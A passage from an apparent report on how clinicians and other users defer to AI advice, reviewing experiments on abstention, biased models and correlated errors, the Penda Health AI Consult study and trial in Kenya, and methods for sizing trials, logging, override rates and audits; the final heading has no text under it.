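For this experiment, that method would have predicted that clinicians would miss treatment for 31% of the conditions present when the AI withheld its prediction, but they missed 42%. A larger dataset wouldn't correct this underestimate, because the simulation assumes that telling clinicians about an abstention has no effect on them.

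The researchers also chose which predictions to withhold by looking up the correct diagnoses, which no hospital will be able to do. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. Real software has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, usually from its own uncertainty, so it would still show its confident mistakes and would probably withhold more correct predictions. Evaluators should test the actual abstention rule and report errors separately for the wrong predictions it shows and the correct ones it withholds.

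Like most of the experiments on deference, this study was an online survey of written cases, and it took about 20 minutes. Clinicians might look harder for a missing diagnosis in a real patient.

The effect may also depend on experience. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used decision support in practice, missed treatments rose by 13 points with abstention, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. Clinicians may learn with use what an abstention means. However, the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups. Hospitals therefore have reason to repeat the test after staff have used the system for a few months, but not to assume that the problem will go away.

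### Advice that is wrong about one group of people

An AI can be accurate for most patients but consistently wrong about a particular group. An earlier experiment by Jabbour and others, published in *JAMA* in 2023, tested how clinicians respond to such a model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients who had respiratory failure. Some of the AI's predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The survey tested purpose-built image models and, according to The Hospitalist, ran from April 2022 to January 2023.

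Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays. For the biased pneumonia model, these highlighted features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. The heat maps should have made the problem easy to spot, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points among clinicians who saw them. Physician's Weekly (2023) reports that the difference between the 11.3-point and 9.1-point falls was not statistically significant.

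If a hospital's model worked like the accurate one for most patients and like the biased one for the 15% who are 80 or over, clinicians' overall accuracy would still rise by about 0.8 percentage points.

Evaluators also have to choose the right groups and types of error to compare. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior authors, gives the example of a model trained on data from doctors who underdiagnosed heart failure in women. The model could learn that women are at lower risk, and clinicians who followed it would miss more cases in women. Evaluators would not detect this if they split the results only by age, or if they split them by sex but looked only at false positives.

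Outside medicine, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested racially biased AI advice about job applicants. They recruited 528 people online in the United States to screen résumés for one of 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five men for interview. Four of the men were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers matched the qualified candidates' work histories for quality. They simulated the AI's recommendations and based some of the biases on the behaviour of real language models.

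For high-status jobs, participants working without AI chose both white candidates and only one of the equally qualified candidates from the other group 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only candidates from the other group. At the 90% rate, about 95% of the white candidates and 55% of the others would get an interview, compared with about 75% of each group without AI.

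A transition table would not show the unfairness here, because the qualified candidates were equally good and no single choice was an error. The unfairness appears only in the selection rates, so evaluators of systems that allocate jobs, loans or hospital beds should compare those rates by group, with and without the AI, as well as count errors.

The experiment is also a mild test of deference because the candidates were equally qualified. Participants could easily break a tie by following the recommendation, without abandoning a better judgement. It would be more worrying if they rejected clearly stronger candidates because the AI recommended someone else. The participants were also not professional recruiters. Even so, in some conditions, those who rated the AI's recommendations as poor followed them to a large extent.

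Some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before screening the résumés, and their choices appeared about 13 points less stereotyped. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the evidence is too weak for employers to rely on such tests as a safeguard yet.

Evidence from a real recruitment platform is more favourable to human involvement. Kaya (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found that recruiters searching by hand produced candidate lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's own lists, and that more human deliberation led to fairer results. The study covered gender, not race, and compared existing working methods without random assignment. But it suggests that participants in the résumé experiment may have agreed so closely with the AI partly because they had four minutes per decision. Researchers could test this by using Wilson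 and colleagues' design and giving some participants four minutes and others twenty.

### When people and the AI miss the same things

Some researchers argue that an inaccurate AI can still make people safer, as long as it fails in different cases than they do. Radpour (2026) makes this argument about laboratory safety in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. A benchmark of hazard identification had treated AI models scoring below 70% as unsafe to deploy. Radpour objects that engineers don't expect any single safeguard to be perfect, and that safety depends on how often all the safeguards fail at once.

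For a person working with an AI, the calculation is:

*share of hazards both miss = share the AI misses × share of those that the person also misses*

In one of Radpour's examples, a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%. If their errors are independent, the person also misses 20% of the hazards that the AI misses, so together they miss 0.30 × 0.20 = 6%. This looks like a large improvement over the person's 20%.

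But a person who relies on the AI may stop looking for hazards it hasn't flagged. If she misses 60% of the hazards that the AI misses, then even if she acts on every hazard it flags, the two together miss 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%. She would have missed 20% without the AI, so nearly all of the benefit is gone. If she misses more than two-thirds of the hazards that the AI misses, she is worse off with it.

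Radpour recognises that errors become correlated when people defer uncritically, and calls this the most dangerous situation. However, Radpour claims, without offering new data, that an AI's errors stay largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention if the AI only advises. The evidence on omission errors gives reason to doubt this claim, because an advisory alarm that stays silent can cause a lapse of attention.

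The argument is stronger for people who would do badly alone. In Radpour's example, a tired night-shift worker misses half of all hazards. With the same AI, their joint miss rate would be 15% if their errors were independent. Tired people may well defer more, but even if she missed 90% of the hazards the AI missed, the joint rate would be 27%, still far below 50%, as long as she acted on the AI's warnings.

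A user might not act on the AI's warnings. Radpour describes false positives as "operational friction" and false negatives as catastrophic, but people can also learn to ignore true alarms after seeing false ones. An evaluation of joint reliability has to measure how people respond both when the AI gives a warning and when it doesn't.

People and AI may miss the same things because the case is hard for both or because the person follows the AI. Testing people without the AI on the cases it gets wrong can separate these causes. In Jabbour and colleagues' abstention study, clinicians working alone made the wrong treatment decision about 27% of the time across all the predictions. If their errors had been independent of the model's, they would have been wrong about as often on the cases where the model was mostly wrong. On those cases, they were wrong 38% of the time without seeing the model's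 predictions and 50% of the time after seeing them. Shared difficulty therefore added about 11 percentage points and deference about 12. A better screen could reduce only the errors from deference. To reduce those from shared difficulty, developers would have to train the model on the cases that clinicians find hard.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also go wrong by treating an AI's agreement as independent confirmation. Suppose a nurse thinks a patient is as likely to be deteriorating as not. His fast pulse triples the odds, to 3 to 1, but he also looks well, which divides them by five. The resulting odds are 3 to 5, so she decides to wait. An AI score based on the same pulse then gives odds of 3 to 1. It contains no new information, but if she treats it as a second opinion, she will triple the odds again, to 9 to 5, and call the doctor.

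*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. In the model, a person and an AI each have pieces of evidence, and the overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person adds the AI's evidence to her own, weighted by how much she trusts the AI. If she ignores a large overlap, a more capable AI can make her less accurate, because it gives her more evidence to count twice.

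With ordinary trust in the AI, ignoring the overlap between its evidence and the user's has a small effect. If a nurse who is right 76% of the time alone consults an AI that is right 66% of the time and uses only evidence she already has, ignoring the overlap would reduce her accuracy to about 75% by Kong and colleagues' formula. Her accuracy would stay at 76% if the AI had no information. She would lose more accuracy only if she also overtrusted the AI.

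Distrusting an AI can partly protect people from counting the same evidence twice, so training users to trust it more could make their decisions worse if it mostly repeats what they already know. Developers can avoid this problem by building systems that add new evidence. For example, a patient deterioration score that uses laboratory results a nurse hasn't read might help her more than an equally accurate score based on the pulse she has just taken.

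It is still unclear how often people count an AI's evidence twice. Kong and colleagues fitted their model to the *ChatBench* data and estimated that users gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Correcting this would have raised accuracy by about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and hardly at all with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. But the overlap between users and models was fairly small, so the data provide little evidence about whether users took it into account.

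Evaluators could test whether nurses count the same evidence twice by showing two groups of nurses the same chart and the same score. They would tell one group that the score comes from the pulse and blood pressure on the chart, and the other that it comes from laboratory results not shown there. If nurses allow for the overlap between the score and the chart, those in the first group should change their minds less often. If both groups change their minds equally often, the first group is probably counting the pulse and blood pressure twice.

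## Moving from simulation to live trials

Most of the experiments described so far used written cases or images, so they can't show how busy staff will treat the advice on a real ward. A hospital can only find out by using the system on real patients, but it can reduce the risk by going in stages: silent running, realistic simulation, a small supervised pilot and then a randomised trial.

### Silent running

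In silent running, the AI scores patients using live data and the software stores the scores, but nobody treating the patients sees them. The hospital learns how often the scores are wrong for its current patients, how many alarms they would trigger per shift and whether they would arrive before the nurse has to decide. Silent running can't show how nurses would respond to the scores.

The last good chance to measure the AI's own accuracy is before nurses can see its score. After that, a correct warning may lead to treatment that prevents the patient from deteriorating, and the warning will then look like a false alarm in the records.

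Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes during a visit. When a clinician finishes a section such as the diagnosis, the screen shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones or red for a safety problem. A red alert pops up, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing. Penda also built a silent mode, which runs the checks without showing clinicians the results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians and ran it in silent mode for the others.

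At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so seeing the alerts made little difference. Without the silent group, whose clinicians did not see the alerts, Penda might have credited the tool with every problem that clinicians fixed after an alert, including those they would have fixed anyway.

Pre-deployment testing had also missed a problem with speed. Once clinicians were using AI Consult at the same time, replies often came too late to help, and Penda had to rework the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. A silent run across all the clinics at once would probably have exposed the delay.

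Silent running also raises an ethical problem. A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died in the silent group after AI Consult had generated several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. Evaluators should decide beforehand whether anyone will read silent output soon enough to act on it. If someone does, patients are better protected, but the silent group no longer represents usual care.

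Before the run starts, the hospital should set limits on missed cases of each serious condition, alarms per nurse and late scores. If the system exceeds any limit, the hospital shouldn't show scores to staff until the maker has fixed the problem and repeated the run.

### High-fidelity simulation

A realistic simulation lets evaluators give dangerous advice without endangering anyone. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six simulated patients with sepsis, the doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, first without a recommendation and then with one. The researchers wrote the recommendations. Four were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme doses.

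In 83% of the 76 unsafe trials, doctors said they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation. The abstract compares 92% for unsafe recommendations with 29% for safe ones, but the 92% also includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion. The 29% includes only doctors who would stop the recommendation, so the fair comparison is 83% with 29%. Many requests for help also had little to do with the bad advice, since doctors asked for a second opinion in 40% of trials before seeing any recommendation.

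Suppose 2% of a real system's recommendations were unsafe and doctors behaved in the same way. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe ones and 284 of the 980 safe ones. Patients would receive about three dangerous doses and lose whatever benefit the 284 stopped safe recommendations offered.

A doctor who would stop an AI from giving a dangerous dose may still shift her own prescription towards that dose. Festor and colleagues measured how far each doctor's own dose moved towards the AI's, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice.

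The 83% is probably too high for ordinary use. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that the AI had not yet been tested prospectively. In a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors who piloted the cases agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels, so most of the errors were fairly obvious. The simulation did capture pressure from a colleague, which a written case can't. When the nurse followed a script urging doctors to accept an unsafe recommendation they had rejected, two junior doctors gave in.

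In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested advice that appeared while the doctor was still questioning the patient. In April and May 2025, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In 140 of these, the doctors saw suggestions from an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The paper lists the assistant's maker among its affiliations.

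After adjustment, the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The unaided doctors could not look anything up, so the gain over usual practice would probably be smaller.

To measure over-reliance, the researchers also ran the assistant during the unaided consultations without showing doctors its output. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who couldn't. Without this comparison, an evaluator might have blamed the assistant for all 29 errors.

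The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, but its interval ran from −2.7 to 36.8, so the study neither established over-reliance nor ruled out a large effect. To detect a rise from 40% to 57% with 80% power, evaluators would need about 130 consultations with wrong suggestions in each group, or around 700 in all at this assistant's error rate. They would need more to account for each doctor seeing several patients.

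In the easiest quarter of cases, accuracy was 7.7 points lower with the assistant. Cusacovich and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they ranked difficulty by the unaided doctors' results. A case those doctors happened to get right would look easy, and the assisted doctors would tend to do worse on it by chance. But most primary care consultations are easier than those in this study, so evaluators should check for such a loss before a live trial.

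A project should stop after simulation if doctors accept unsafe advice more often than the safety claim allows, or if they reject so much good advice that the expected benefit disappears. A good result justifies only a pilot, because doctors in a simulation have no competing work and their decisions have no consequences.

### A small supervised pilot

In a pilot, a few trained staff use the system with real patients while a senior clinician reviews the advice and the decisions, ideally before anyone acts on them. The pilot shows whether the system fits the work. When Penda first tried running AI Consult's checks as patients left for the pharmacy or laboratory, clinicians had often already explained the plan and were reluctant to change it. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes another mismatch, in which the system flagged missing blood pressure readings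 in children, which Penda does not routinely take.

User approval is weak evidence of safety. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* reports a pilot in rural Kenya in which 50 trained staff used a language-model tool for 550 newborns. Among users, 92% agreed that it was useful. Independent experts rated 75% of its recommendations correct and 15% partly correct, leaving about 10% that were neither. Whether the tool is ready for a larger trial depends on how dangerous the errors were and how many of them the staff caught.

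The choice of reviewers also matters. Penda's own team audited 100 uses of an early version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%. If the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 3 in 10,000. The two reviews must have differed in their standards, cases or version of the tool, and a hospital would be unwise to rely only on an in-house review.

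A pilot should stop if the records can't show what the user saw. During Penda's first month with the new version, an infant with low oxygen levels died after AI Consult had generated several red alerts recommending oxygen. Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen them, because the software did not yet display red alerts reliably or record acknowledgements. The pilot should also pause if a wrong recommendation nearly reaches a patient, until the team knows why the user accepted it.

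### Penda's 2025 study

Penda's rollout ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 in 15 clinics, where 57 clinicians used AI Consult and 49 worked without it. After the first month, managers coached staff and showed each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians using AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the others.

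A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. In the main period, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with AI Consult (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and treatment errors were 13% less common (7% to 18%). We calculate from the published figures that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without AI Consult and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

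The headline total of 39,849 visits seems to be a mistake. The paper's account of who was included gives 39,579, and its counts for the two groups add up to the same number. This doesn't affect the error rates, which come from the rated sample.

The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and OpenAI also funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters. The random allocation and blinded rating limit how much this could have influenced the results. The raters saw only the notes, which is a more serious weakness. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end the notes of clinicians using it had a median length of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from better recording of the same care. Errors in history-taking, where fuller notes would help most, fell by 32%, more than any other kind.

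The study also provides a way to test for omission errors. Raters still found a treatment error in 34% of visits where AI Consult's last check of the treatment was green. If a green tick makes clinicians less careful, those who see it should make more errors than those from whom it is hidden. Evaluators could test this by comparing the two groups on visits where the first check was green.

### The 2026 trial

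*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a separate trial that followed up the patients. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The tool used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

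The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned the patients and a panel of family doctors judged the reported events, and neither group knew who had used the tool. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The raw failure rate was therefore slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), and a ratio below 1 favours the tool.

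The most likely reason is that the two groups had different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group, while Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%. If patients at some clinics were more likely to have treatment failures, whichever group had more of those patients would look worse. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

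| Treatment failures | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X | 35 of 3,500 (1.0%) | 20 of 2,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic Y | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 64 of 2,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 75 of 4,500 (1.7%) | 84 of 4,500 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the total rises because more of the patients seen with it attend clinic Y. In the real trial, the statistical model adjusted for clinic and clinician, and the estimate favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics.

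The adjusted figure is the better estimate, since the mix of clinics had nothing to do with the tool, but it is based on only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic. The choice of analysis could also decide whether a safety claim passes. The adjusted interval is equivalent to between 13 fewer and 1 more failures per 1,000 patients. The raw difference is 1.5 more, with an interval from roughly 4 fewer to 7 more, which would probably be wider if it allowed for patients who share a clinician. If a hospital had set a margin of 5 extra failures per 1,000, only the adjusted result would have passed. Evaluators should name the deciding analysis before the trial starts, and randomise separately within each clinic to keep the mix similar.

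### Better notes without better outcomes

In the trial, reviewers again preferred the notes of clinicians who had AI Consult. The odds of a reviewer agreeing more strongly that the diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Specific measures of care did not clearly improve. Clinicians with the tool prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients, compared with 79% for clinicians without it. They used antibiotics correctly, including by withholding them, for 42% of these patients, compared with 46% without the tool.

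Even a real reduction in errors may have little effect on patients within two weeks. In the 2025 study, about half of visits had a treatment error, while only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Many illnesses seen in primary care get better whatever the clinician does, and an untreated risk of diabetes causes no symptoms that soon.

If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented 13% of failures just as it prevented 13% of errors, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%. A trial would need about 92,000 patients to detect that drop with 80% power, or 139,000 with the AI Consult trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, co-author Bilal Mateen also says a trial would need 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

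Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red-alert responses and rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 72% of cases.

Some outcome measures can make poor care look better. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere after receiving an inappropriate medicine (7.9%) than after receiving only appropriate ones (12.3%). A patient given an unnecessary antibiotic may feel well looked after. If a tool prevented such prescriptions, more patients might seek care elsewhere, and an evaluator who counted those visits as failures would conclude that the tool had made care worse.

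### What "safe" can mean

The abstract of the trial states that assistance from the model "was safe". In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, investigator Alastair Denniston also concludes that AI can be integrated safely into clinical work. Their evidence is that reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths) to the tool. The paper's discussion is more careful, stating that the lack of a difference between groups is not evidence of equivalent safety and that the trial set no non-inferiority margin in advance.

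A low rate of harm is possible even if a trial records no harmful events. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no events among *n* patients is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. For 4,693 patients, this upper limit on *r* is about 1 in 1,560. Penda has around 400,000 visits a year, so at that rate the tool could seriously harm about 250 patients annually.

This limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every event the tool causes. They would probably notice if AI Consult had recommended a dangerous drug, but they could hardly tell whether a clinician would have examined a child again if the screen had not shown a green tick. In the 2025 study, Penda's review of safety reports found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm, but three in which it failed to suggest a safer alternative. In one of these, a woman in early pregnancy received a medicine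 she should not have had. The reviewers classed the tool as having had no effect on these visits. That may be right, but they would have reached the same conclusion if the lack of a warning had reassured the clinician.

Comparing total events doesn't require judging what caused each one. In the trial, 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without it died or went to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with both a large reduction in the odds of serious harm and a near doubling.

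Red-alert advice can also be unsafe. The experts rated 42 of the 1,000 responses (4.2%) as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. AI Consult checks each section after the clinician has filled it in, so the stored notes can show the clinician's plan before and after each alert. Researchers can use these notes to count harmful switches in live care, where such switches should be far more common than deaths.

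### How many patients a trial needs

For 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance test, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two event rates. The formula treats patients as independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The intracluster correlation measures this similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. To allow for it, evaluators multiply *n* by the design effect:

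*design effect = 1 + (patients per cluster − 1) × intracluster correlation*

With 94 patients per clinician, as in Penda's trial, and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1.93. If the trial randomised whole clinics instead, with 584 patients in each and the same correlation, the design effect would be 6.83.

| Patients needed per group | Independent patients | Randomised by clinician | Randomised by clinic |
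|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate falls from 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,500 | 15,800 |
| Event rate rises from 2.0% to 2.5% | 13,800 | 26,600 | 94,300 |
| Event rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 45,400 | 160,600 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect the change in the first row, a halving of treatment failures, and assumed a design effect of 1.5. The trial was therefore far too small to detect the change in the second row, which matters more for safety. That would require 26,600 patients per group. At 94 patients per clinician, each group would need about 280 clinicians, nearly three times as many as the whole trial had.

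An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could have recommended stopping the trial. Such a board can respond to a single alarming case, but it can learn little from early totals. With 500 patients in each group, even a doubling of failures from 10 to 20 would not be statistically significant. Evaluators should therefore set rules for pausing a trial that don't depend on these totals, such as pausing after one death in which the clinician changed a correct plan after wrong advice.

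### Randomising patients, clinicians or sites

Randomising individual patients needs the smallest sample, but each clinician then works both with and without the AI and may use what she learns from it when treating control patients. This spread of an effect into the control group is called contamination. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool and hardly changed among the others. If Penda had randomised patients, the control patients would have benefited from that learning too.

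Penda randomised clinicians for this reason, but some contamination was still likely. Clinicians in the same clinic talk to each other, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool. The trial also began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same chain of clinics, so some control clinicians had probably just spent weeks using the tool. Randomising whole clinics would have avoided most of the contamination between colleagues, but it would have required a larger sample, as the table shows.

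Contamination makes a benefit harder to demonstrate, so researchers often describe it as a conservative bias. It is not conservative when the claim is about safety, because it also hides harm and makes a dangerous system more likely to look equivalent to usual care. Low use has the same effect. A system that everybody ignores will pass a non-inferiority test, so evaluators should always report how often staff saw the advice and acted on it.

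Randomising patients can also make it hard to tell whether doctors copy the AI. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomised 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. A chatbot built on a model the researchers call GPT-4.0 mini interviewed some of the patients and gave the specialist a report before the consultation. A classifier could not distinguish specialists' notes on these patients from their notes on the rest, which the researchers take as compelling evidence that specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but any habits that specialists picked up from the reports could have affected their notes on all patients, and the classifier could easily miss a few copied misdiagnoses.

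*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed a similar experiment in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin. It randomised whether a judge deciding on bail received a score estimating each arrested person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime. Providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

The researchers also had to deal with missing outcomes. If a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a crime after release, so counting new crimes doesn't show which detentions were mistakes. They used the randomisation, with some further assumptions, to estimate the score's effect separately for people who would offend if released and people who would not. Evaluators have the same problem on the ward, because when a nurse calls the doctor and the patient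 recovers, they can't observe whether he would have recovered anyway.

### Reporting standards

Two reporting standards cover the last two stages. DECIDE-AI (Vasey and colleagues, 2022) is for small, early evaluations of AI decision support in live care. Researchers using it should describe the users, how they worked with the system, and any errors or safety problems. CONSORT-AI (Liu and colleagues, 2020) extends the usual standard for randomised trials. Researchers using it should state the AI's version, explain how its output contributed to decisions, and either report an analysis of its errors or justify not having one.

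Because Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI and the extension for cluster-randomised trials, readers can find the model's release date, the numbers from each clinic and the protocol deviations, and can see that the groups had different mixes of clinics. Researchers could follow both AI standards without counting helpful and harmful switches, so a hospital that wants those counts should write them into the trial protocol, along with a plan for storing each clinician's decision before the advice appears.

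## Monitoring reliance, skill and errors after release

A trial shows how one group of people used one version of a system over a limited period, and that use may change after release. Nurses who were suspicious of a deterioration score in its first month may stop checking it after a winter with few incidents. A ward with eight patients per nurse during the trial may have twelve a year later. At Penda's clinics, clinicians' response to red alerts changed within weeks once managers began coaching them. The maker may also replace the model. Nurses who seldom assess patients without the score may become less able to do it.

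The AI itself may perform worse than its users think. Sánchez cites an independent check of a sepsis model already in clinical use. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Routine use had not exposed the problem, because a nurse who sees a few wrong scores can't tell whether they are chance errors or part of a pattern.

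### What to log

For each recommendation, the hospital should store:

- the version of the system and exactly what the screen showed, including any explanation
- the user's first view, if she gave one before seeing the advice
- her final decision and how long she took over it
- what later happened to the patient

In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Lee (2026) argues for measuring reliance from logs like these, because people's reported trust in a system predicts their behaviour poorly. One of Lee's measures, "changed-to-wrong", counts harmful switches.

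The nurse's first view is the hardest item to get. Asking for it every time would probably make nurses defer less than usual, so the hospital could ask nurses for it with a random 5% of patients instead.

Review time is easy to record but hard to interpret. If nurses take 15 seconds per patient instead of 40, they may have become faster readers or stopped reading the chart. Comparing patients whose chart contradicts the score with patients whose chart supports it can help distinguish the two. Nurses who check the chart should take longer when it contradicts the score, so if that difference disappears, they have probably stopped checking.

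Missing usage records can limit even a very large study. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a comparison of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system. Between October 2022 and February 2023, 42 facilities received GI Genius, software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and 97 did not. The share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those without it. But the researchers had no record of which procedures used the software, so they couldn't compare doctors' aided and unaided work.

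Logs also record how individual staff behave. Lee recommends aggregating and anonymising them where privacy is a concern. The hospital should also promise not to use them for discipline, because nurses who expect punishment for following wrong advice may start overriding good advice.

### Why override rates mislead

The override rate is the share of recommendations that users reject. It needs no knowledge of the right answer, so hospitals can track it daily. Suppose it falls from 12% to 6% in a year. This invented example shows two ways that could happen:

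| Per 1,000 recommendations | At launch | Later, with better advice | Later, with less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 150 | 60 | 150 |
| Wrong advice overridden | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Right advice overridden | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Override rate | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Wrong advice followed | 50 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose nurses catch two-thirds of the errors in an AI system's advice, and then start overriding the advice less often. If the advice has improved, they still catch two-thirds of the errors, and there are fewer to catch. If the advice is no better and nurses are checking it less, so that they catch only one-third of the same number of errors, they follow twice as much wrong advice as before. A steady override rate can be just as misleading if the advice gets worse while nurses check less.

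The rate is still worth monitoring as a warning sign. A sudden change after an update, or on only one ward, is a good reason to review the individual cases.

### Auditing for harmful deference

In an audit, reviewers take a random sample of recommendations, work out which were wrong and check whether users followed them. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, a sample of 1,000 recommendations will contain about 50 wrong ones. If users followed 20 of those, the estimated rate of following wrong advice is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 54%.

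If the hospital's limit were 30%, that interval would be too wide to show whether users were within it. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either side would take about 370 wrong recommendations, which means auditing about 7,400 recommendations in total. Changes are even harder to detect. If the true rate rose from 40% to 60%, two audits of 1,000 recommendations each, one before the rise and one after, would have only about a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

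The 40% also includes nurses who would have made the same mistake without the score. Suppose the nurses' logged first views were right in 38 of the 50 cases and wrong in 12, and the nurses kept all 12 wrong views. Then only 8 of the 20 mistakes came from abandoning a right view, and the harmful-switch rate is 8 out of 38, or 21%. If first views weren't logged, the hospital can show the 50 records without the score to other nurses, to estimate how many would have been right unaided.

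Reviewers should judge each case without seeing the nurse's decision and, as with test cases, a second reviewer should recheck every apparent AI error.

When true outcomes arrive late or cost too much to establish, Lee suggests sampling, or using signals such as disagreements and escalations. Disagreements are good for finding errors that users caught. But if a nurse accepts a wrong score, the log can show a disagreement only if it also recorded her initial judgment, so an audit has to include plenty of cases in which the user accepted the advice.

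### Planted cases in live work

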